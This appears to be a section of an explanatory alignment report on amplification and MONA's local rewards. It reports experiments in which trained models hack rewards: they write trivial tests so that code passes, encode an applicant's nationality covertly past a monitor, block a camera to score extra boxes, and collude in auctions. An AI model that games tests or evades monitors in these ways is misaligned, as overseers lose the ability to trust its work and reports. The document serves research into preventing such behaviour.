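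In 2016 Christiano proposed two remedies, one for occasional failures and another for inputs that make every copy fail.

### Voting out occasional failures

Reliability amplification combines several agents that usually behave well into a group that fails less often. Amplification needs something like this because dividing a task creates more chances for it to go wrong. If an answer depends on ten pieces, each bad 1% of the time, and one bad piece ruins the answer, about 10% of answers are bad.

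Christiano's procedure takes three agents, lets them talk, and has each propose an action. The agents vote for all the proposals they approve of, and the group picks at random among those with the most votes. With a failure rate of 1%, two or more agents are bad only about 0.03% of the time. Usually, then, there is at most one bad agent, and the result depends on whether the two good ones can recognise its proposal:

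| Chance that a lone bad proposal wins | Failure rate of the group | Failure rate of an answer built from ten such groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.03% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 0.32% | 3.2% |
| 33% | 1% | about 10% |

The first row is the only one where a round of voting removes more risk than dividing the task adds. In the last row, the agents can't tell good proposals from bad ones, so voting achieves nothing.

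Good agents may also have trouble agreeing. If a question has 99 good answers and one bad one, and the agents pick at random and can't recognise each other's good answers, voting won't bring the failure rate below 1%. For a task with several steps, three good agents may have three different plans, and choosing one agent's first step commits the group to that agent unless the others can continue its plan. The agents also need similar abilities. Two people debating a malicious superintelligence would probably lose the argument even though they held most of the votes.

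### Keeping a bad argument out of sight

Voting doesn't help if the same input misleads every voter. In Christiano's example, a clever argument convinces a copy of him to sabotage the group, and showing it to ten copies convinces all ten. Security amplification is meant to make a group harder to mislead than any of its members by breaking the input into pieces so simple that no piece can mislead the person who reads it.

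This requires a measure of simplicity. Christiano imagines picking a question at random, and writes μ(Q) for the probability of picking question Q. Its complexity is

k(Q) = −log μ(Q),

so likelier questions are simpler. Half the time, he would pick by choosing a larger question at random and taking one of its N subquestions. A subquestion that could come from many larger questions is therefore likelier than one that could come from only a few. "When did it happen?" might come from a question about the Great Depression or one about the Spanish flu. With N = 16, a subquestion is sure to be simpler than the larger question it came from if it could equally well have come from more than 2 × 16 = 32 of them.

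If every subquestion has to be simpler in this sense, a chain of subquestions can't return to an earlier question either. But Christiano was sure this wasn't the right definition of "simpler". He also needed the simplest questions to be safe. He felt fairly comfortable assuming that none of 100 million random questions would corrupt a careful overseer, though he wouldn't have assumed the same of 10³⁰ questions. He thought a developer could test the smaller number directly.

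The group loses some abilities under this method. If nobody is allowed to read a whole French sentence, the translation gets worse, and after enough rounds the group may only be able to look up words in a dictionary. Christiano doesn't know whether people limited to such simple questions could still solve hard problems together.

Persuasive arguments are the hardest case, because somebody has to judge whether each step follows. The group can have one copy evaluate the argument and others review a summary of that evaluation. But an argument might convince the first copy, then the copy that reviews its reasoning, then the next reviewer, and so on. Further rounds of security amplification wouldn't stop such an argument. Christiano was unsure whether it should be called misleading, and found it hard to construct a plausible example.

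### What people have tried

Christiano wrote code for the voting scheme and spent part of a summer experimenting with breaking inputs into pieces. This made him more optimistic about the idea, but he was ambivalent about whether it was practical. He later added a note that his specific method for breaking up inputs can't work on its own, although he still found the general approach plausible. Another researcher began studying how an overseer's mistakes affect small-scale amplification, but left the field in 2020.

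The evidence for voting is better on clear-cut tasks. According to *Error correction works with above-chance oracles and decorrelated checks*, a language-model system called MAKER completed a million steps without an error by voting across independent samples. Unlike a recommendation to a hospital, each step had an answer that a program could verify with certainty. Without such a test, error correction can still work if checkers approve right answers more often than wrong ones and their mistakes are independent enough.

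Suppose half of all answers are right, and a checker approves 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones. An answer that passes one check is right 60% of the time, and an answer that passes ten independent checks is right 98% of the time. If the ten checkers are copies that always agree, an answer that passes all ten is still right only 60% of the time.

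## What experiments show, and what local rewards cost

The hospital examples show a component's incentives, but only experiments can show what training produces. In the closest direct test, Farquhar and colleagues compared ordinary reinforcement learning with MONA, Google DeepMind's method of training each step of a task on its own score. They used three small environments, each designed so that an agent could earn more reward by spreading a trick over several steps.

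### The two objectives

Let s₀ be the present situation and a₀ the action the agent takes in it, with s₁ and a₁ for the next step, and so on. The reward for a step is r, and γ is the factor that discounts later rewards. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the agent to choose the a₀ that maximises

r(s₀,a₀) + average of [ γ r(s₁,a₁) + γ² r(s₂,a₂) + … ],

where the sum continues to the end of the task. MONA trains it to choose the a₀ that maximises

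r(s₀,a₀) + A(s₀,a₀).

A is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. It replaces everything in the square brackets. In practice, the developer lets the agent work through a whole task, splits the record into single steps, adds the approval to each step's reward, and trains on each step as if it were a complete task.

Farquhar and colleagues use causal influence diagrams to prove that a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the current step's state, reward and approval. An ordinary agent also has an incentive to control all the later states and rewards. A MONA agent can still gain by misleading whoever approves its current step, because it has an incentive to control that approval.

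In the two language-model environments, both kinds of training used the same scores for each step. They differed only in whether a later step's score could affect the training of an earlier one. This matters for trees because a developer might score every component separately and then train on the total. Lindner told Filan that "process supervision" now usually means scoring each step and training on the sum. The MONA experiments show that this doesn't prevent manipulation across steps.

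### Writing tests, then code

In the first environment, a language model reads a simple programming problem, writes ten test cases for it, and then writes a program to solve it. The developer is assumed to have no reliable tests, so the program's score is the share of the model's own tests that it passes, minus a small penalty for length. A separate language model scores the tests for validity and correctness, but its instructions don't mention how much of the problem the tests cover.

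The intended behaviour is to write varied tests and a program that solves the problem. The trick is to write tests that are correct but trivial, so that almost any program passes. Farquhar and colleagues gave the tests a tenth of the weight of the program. With otherwise invented scores, the sums might come out like this:

| Tests | Weighted score for tests | Score for program | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
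| Ten varied tests | 0.09 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| One trivial test, ten times | 0.08 | 1.00 | 1.08 |

An ordinary agent compares the totals and writes trivial tests, while a MONA agent compares 0.09 with 0.08 when writing tests and writes varied ones.

The models behaved roughly this way. In one problem, the agents had to write a program that sorts a list. The MONA agent's program sorted the list. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. Leaving out the sorting command also made the program 8 characters shorter, which reduced its length penalty by 0.016.

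Farquhar and colleagues ran each kind of training ten times and reported the results as curves, without final figures. The ordinary agents earned more of the reward used in training, but their programs did worse on reliable tests that the researchers had held back. Both kinds of agent tried the trick during training, but only ordinary training reinforced it.

It is less clear why trivial tests should score even slightly lower than varied ones, since they are valid and correct, which is all the instructions ask for. When Filan raised this, Lindner said that the scoring model probably gave higher scores to thorough tests anyway, as a person might. The team never tried scoring correctness alone. Lindner thought the agent would still write ordinary tests in that case, because it starts out doing so and nothing in the training would change that. But both kinds of test would then earn the same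 local reward, so the reward wouldn't steer the agent toward either.

MONA also did not prevent a trick that takes only one step. On its second turn, the model can write a program that recognises each test input and returns the expected output without solving the problem. The model sometimes did this, and the length penalty was partly meant to discourage it. Lindner said it happened more under ordinary training, but he didn't know why.

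Farquhar and colleagues started with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 model that was already good at problems like these. To leave room for improvement, they told it that it was a bad programmer and should write an incorrect solution. They believe this subtly affected what the model tried and learned.

### Reviewing loan applications

The second environment is the loan task, in which the model decides on an application using only its own summary of it. The model is meant to ignore the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalises summaries that mention it. A correct decision scores 1 and a wrong one scores −1. Cash flow alone gives the right decision only 70% of the time, so a model that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, while one that uses it can reach 1.

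| | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward for decisions | Above 0.4 | About 0.4 |
| Average monitor penalty, out of 1 | Below 0.002 | Below 0.002 |
| Effect of changing only the stated nationality | Decisions become much less accurate | Almost none |

The results come from five runs of each kind. Judged by the monitor's scores alone, both models would have seemed to behave well. The difference appeared when the researchers changed only the nationality on an application. The ordinary model's decisions then changed, so its summaries must have been conveying nationality without stating it.

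In a tree, the summary would be a component's answer and the decision would be its parent's. Ordinary training produced summaries slanted to influence the decision, and MONA's local rewards prevented this. The test with changed nationalities also measures slant directly, which is hard to do with a monitor that reads one answer at a time.

Early in ordinary training, the slanted summaries also influenced a frozen copy of the model that had never learned to interpret them. Later, the trained model became better than the frozen copy at using them. So a slanted answer can influence a parent that isn't cooperating, and training the parent together with the component that writes the answer can make the slant more effective.

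MONA doesn't stop the model from using nationality if a trace of it gets into the summary by accident, because the second step is still rewarded for correct decisions. Lindner guessed that stronger training might have found such a trace. He thought such accidents were more likely here than when a model has to convey more than one simple fact.

### A camera and two boxes

The third environment is the grid world where an agent can block a camera and push two boxes into a hole instead of one. The agent earns 1 for each box and loses 0.01 for each move. The camera ends the task when it sees a box go in. Suppose the agent could finish with one box in 5 moves, or block the camera and push in both in 15. The first plan earns 0.95 and the second earns 1.85. The researchers' true measure counts the second box as −1 instead of 1, which makes the second plan worth −0.15.

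For the version trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, Heath took these results from the MONA team's released data:

| | Ordinary training | MONA with exact approval |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked the camera and exploited it | 91.5% | 0.0% |
| Did the task as intended | 7.7% | 99.9% |
| Failed | 0.7% | 0.1% |

Heath confirmed the contrast from the stored results without repeating the full training. The approval was also unusually good, because Farquhar and colleagues first trained an agent on the true measure and then judged each move by that agent's prospects.

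To test whether MONA avoided the trick only because its agents never came across it, the researchers started training from an agent that always blocked the camera. MONA training removed this behaviour in about as many steps as it took to teach the intended behaviour from scratch. The short horizon therefore changes what training reinforces, as well as what the agent tries.

Without approval, the agent had to look further ahead to do the task at all, but it exploited the camera less than an agent with very inaccurate approval. In versions where blocking the camera took two or three boxes, the agent could look further ahead without learning the trick. A developer who knew how many steps the shortest trick takes could use this to choose a horizon, but developers usually won't know that.

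Looking further ahead doesn't always help an agent find the best plan. Farquhar and colleagues describe a choice between two paths, and Lindner recalled the rewards as roughly these:

| Path | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | 1 | −10 | 100 | 91 |
| Lower | −1 | 10 | −100 | −91 |

An agent that counts only the first step takes the upper path because 1 is more than −1. An agent that counts two steps compares −9 with 9 and takes the lower path. An agent that counts all three takes the upper path, like the first agent. In the same way, a myopic agent could start a harmful plan because its first step happens to score well. Farquhar and colleagues therefore couldn't prove that a short horizon rules out any particular class of tricks, though they think such accidents are much less dangerous than deliberate planning.

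Heath's best agent with learned approval never cheated, but in 88% of episodes it didn't behave as intended either. Simple classifiers supplied its approval, and it trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work. Heath ran most settings only once. As Heath notes, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat, so the result is weak evidence about whether learned approval is safe.

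### What carries over to amplification and debate

The small language-model experiments support the central claim about local rewards. One set of weights produced both answers, as in a tree, where copies of one model produce the answers. Training on the sum of the two scores slanted the earlier answer, but training each answer only on its own score did not.

These tasks had only two steps, however, and no parent had to combine or choose between several components' answers. Most of the scores also came from outside the model in training. A frozen model scored the tests and summaries, and the loan decisions were scored against known labels. Only the program's score depended on the model's own work, because the model had written the tests used to score it. In amplification, the overseer gets help from the model in training, so a mistake the model learns could also distort later scores. Farquhar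 and colleagues expect that MONA will need to be combined with methods that improve the overseer's judgement, because it can't deal with misleading answers that succeed in one step.

They also point out that MONA removes a reason to manipulate but can't guarantee that the model won't. A model that picked up a persistent character elsewhere in training may pursue plans that its present rewards don't encourage. The experiments measured behaviour, so they can't show whether the model's motives were local.

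They suggest using the largest step that the overseer can judge accurately, as long as the agent can't do unacceptable harm within it. Lindner gave the example of judging a research agent's approach after an hour instead of its result after a day. The same advice applies to subquestions, because a component that gets a whole day and a set of tools for one subquestion could carry out a long series of manipulative actions before its local reward arrives.

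The results are less useful for debate, because debaters have to plan across the whole exchange. Farquhar and colleagues describe a version of MONA with a longer horizon, which counts the real rewards for a fixed number of steps and then adds approval. If the horizon covers a whole debate, this is ordinary reinforcement learning within the debate. Debaters could then learn the kind of slanting seen in the summaries, and their opponents would have to catch it.

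An unsuccessful experiment came closer to testing whether debaters would spare each other. Two agents competed in a series of auctions, and each was guaranteed to value the item more in half of them. Suppose the first agent values an item at 10 and the second values it at 8. If they compete, the first wins at a price of about 8 and gains about 2. If the second holds back, the first can win for 0.01 and gain 9.99, and they can swap roles next time. But if the second agent counts only the present auction, it has no reason to hold back, since it could outbid the first with 0.02 and gain 7.98.

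Farquhar and colleagues expected ordinary training across the whole series of auctions to produce this kind of collusion, and they expected MONA, which treated each auction as one step, to prevent it. Agents trained with MONA did bid up to their limits. But agents given ordinary training ended up doing the same, even though they had tried colluding during training and earned more when they did. The researchers blame the difficulty of training two agents over long episodes. Since collusion never became stable, the experiment couldn't show whether myopia prevents it.

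### What only the final result can teach

Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because they thought developers could still notice and correct most reward hacking and that MONA might make agents less capable. Their experiments can't show how much less capable, because each used a flawed reward, so an agent that was worse at maximising the reward could be better at the real task.

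Scoring each answer on its own leaves out information that the final result provides. Suppose the component that reports scanner A's failures can give either a yearly total or the date of each failure. The overseer finds the total clearer and scores it 0.9, and scores the dates 0.8. But a parent component that sees the dates sometimes notices that the failures happened during heatwaves, and recommends better cooling instead of a new scanner. Say the hospital is satisfied with 85% of recommendations based on dates and 70% of those based on totals.

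A local reward trains the component to give totals, while a shared outcome reward can train it to give dates, even if nobody realises why the dates help. An overseer who foresaw that the dates would be useful could score them higher, but that requires the kind of forecast Ngo worried about.

*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) studies this kind of learning in a simple puzzle. A model sees the links of two separate chains, jumbled together, and has to name the last point on the chain that contains a given starting point. It can't do this in a single step, but it can if it writes down one point after another. With suitable training data, rewarding only the final answer is provably enough for the model to learn the intermediate steps. To reward those steps locally, a developer would already have to know that following the chain is a good method.

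The loan experiment had a similar gap, because the model wasn't rewarded for including in the summary what the decision would need. MONA still did well. Lindner thinks this was because each application had only five to ten relevant facts and the summary could be any length, so the model could repeat them all. He expects decisions would be worse if the applications were long and the summaries had to be short. He proposes that the scoring model also judge whether the summary seems to include everything relevant.

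But a shared outcome reward can't reinforce only the useful lessons. In the programming environment, trivial tests made passing easier, and the model learned this through ordinary training, just as it would learn the value of the dates. Whether such a lesson is desirable depends on how accurately the developer can score the final result.

Lindner doesn't think MONA would be limited to human ability, because he finds research proposals much easier to judge than to write. If he's right, MONA would mainly miss plans that turn out well but that nobody could recognise as good in advance.

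### Training recursive models and teams of subagents

Developers now build language-model systems that resemble amplification trees. In the systems studied in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026), a model can open a separate workspace for a subproblem, solve it there and return only the answer to its parent. The component solving the subproblem can't read the rest of the tree, but its reward isn't necessarily local. If training rewards every component whenever the root answer scores well, it can reinforce a slanted phrase that helped raise that score, even if the component that wrote it never saw the root question.

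Some training methods avoid this by focusing on the root model. *Recursive Language Models* (2025) describes an 8-billion-parameter model trained mainly to manage a long document and decide when to call other models. The researchers treated the calls as ordinary requests that needed no special training. They report "substantial gains" from 48 hours of computing time on H100 chips.

*Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) describes a method that comes closer to local training. A teacher model demonstrated how to solve one task in a chain and pass the next to a new call. These calls were fake, and a program supplied their answers. The researchers kept 2,277 demonstrations in which the teacher's answer to its own task passed a check, plus 202 in which it stopped correctly after two failures. They then trained a 27-billion-parameter model to imitate these. A demonstration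 couldn't be selected for its influence on later calls, because those calls didn't depend on it. The method aims to help the model handle new combinations of tasks, and it suggests that a model can learn to delegate without a shared outcome reward.

Other projects, including *AOrchestra* (2026) and *E³-Orch* (2026), train an orchestrator, a model that divides a task and assigns the parts to subagents. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) describes a larger example, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5.

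| System | What the training changes | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| *AOrchestra* | The orchestrator | Performance on the whole task, minus a charge for its cost |
| *E³-Orch* | The orchestrator, with frozen subagents | Performance, low cost, and complete plans that the subagents can carry out |
| Kimi K2.5 | The orchestrator with frozen subagents, then both together | Performance, parallel work and finishing |

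In Kimi K2.5, the reward is

performance + λ₁ × parallel work + λ₂ × finishing,

and Moonshot gradually reduces the weights λ₁ and λ₂ during training. The company reports an orchestrator that can run up to 100 subagents and coordinate up to 1,500 steps. The survey notes that the full algorithm isn't public, so outsiders can't easily reproduce the result or tell exactly how much credit each subagent gets.

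*E³-Orch* shows how a developer can learn which subquestions are worth asking. Its method tries several decisions from the same point in a task, continues from each and compares the results. In the hospital example, it could ask for totals in one branch and dates in another, then reinforce the question that led to the better recommendation. A local reward doesn't allow this comparison because it scores each component only on its own answer.

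Freezing the subagents prevents training from teaching them to slant their answers, but the orchestrator can still learn to ask for slanted ones. Suppose the developer slightly prefers recommendations of scanner B because it is newer. The orchestrator might learn to ask one subagent what problems hospitals have had with A, and another what hospitals like about B. Both could answer honestly and still give the parent a biased picture. The MONA team saw a similar effect when they rewarded summaries according to a frozen model's loan decisions.

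The rewards in the table wouldn't discourage any of this. A slanted answer that improves the measured result also raises the performance term, and it need not affect cost, parallel work or whether the system finishes. So good scores on these measures don't show that the subanswers were unslanted. Someone would have to measure the slant separately, as Farquhar and colleagues did when they changed only the nationality.

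### When a nearer reward works better

In practice, a shared outcome reward also makes it hard to tell which component deserves the credit. In the example with dates and totals, each recommendation either satisfies the hospital or doesn't. The developer would need about 60 recommendations of each kind before the difference between 85% and 70% was twice its standard error. If the component's choice made a tenth of that difference, the developer would need roughly a hundred times as many. A consistent overseer who scores the reports directly can show a preference after reading one of each.

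*Breaking the Long Horizon* (2026), a study of long-form writing, compares scoring a whole piece with scoring it segment by segment, and found a large advantage for segment scores. Training on the whole-piece score was unstable. Adding a penalty for moving too far from the original model stabilised training, but quality levelled off at about 3.3 on the researchers' scale. With segment scores, quality reached about 4.3 and was still rising.

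Scoring the segments increased the time per training step from 45.2 to 52.8 seconds. But an 8-billion-parameter model trained this way reached the target quality in 300 steps, or about 4.4 hours, while training on the whole score was still unstable after 450 steps, or about 5.7 hours. The researchers argue that segments interfere with one another more as their number grows, because a bad segment can reduce the credit a good one gets.

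This is evidence that shorter horizons don't always make models less capable. It doesn't show how well strictly local rewards would work in a tree, where the best answer to a subquestion may depend on what another component finds. It also measures quality rather than manipulation, and a segment could still score well by misleading the scorer.

*Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026) takes a position between the two. When an orchestrator assigns several subagents in turn, the final reward arrives only at the end of the whole task. In the usual design, feedback from a subagent arrives only when that subagent finishes, often after dozens of steps, which the paper treats as a drawback. The paper's method uses subagent feedback to train the orchestrator. This feedback arrives sooner than the final reward, but it isn't strictly local, because it depends on what happened after the orchestrator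 assigned the work. If the orchestrator can influence a subagent to return favourable feedback, it can gain from manipulation that a score given before the subagent started would not reward.
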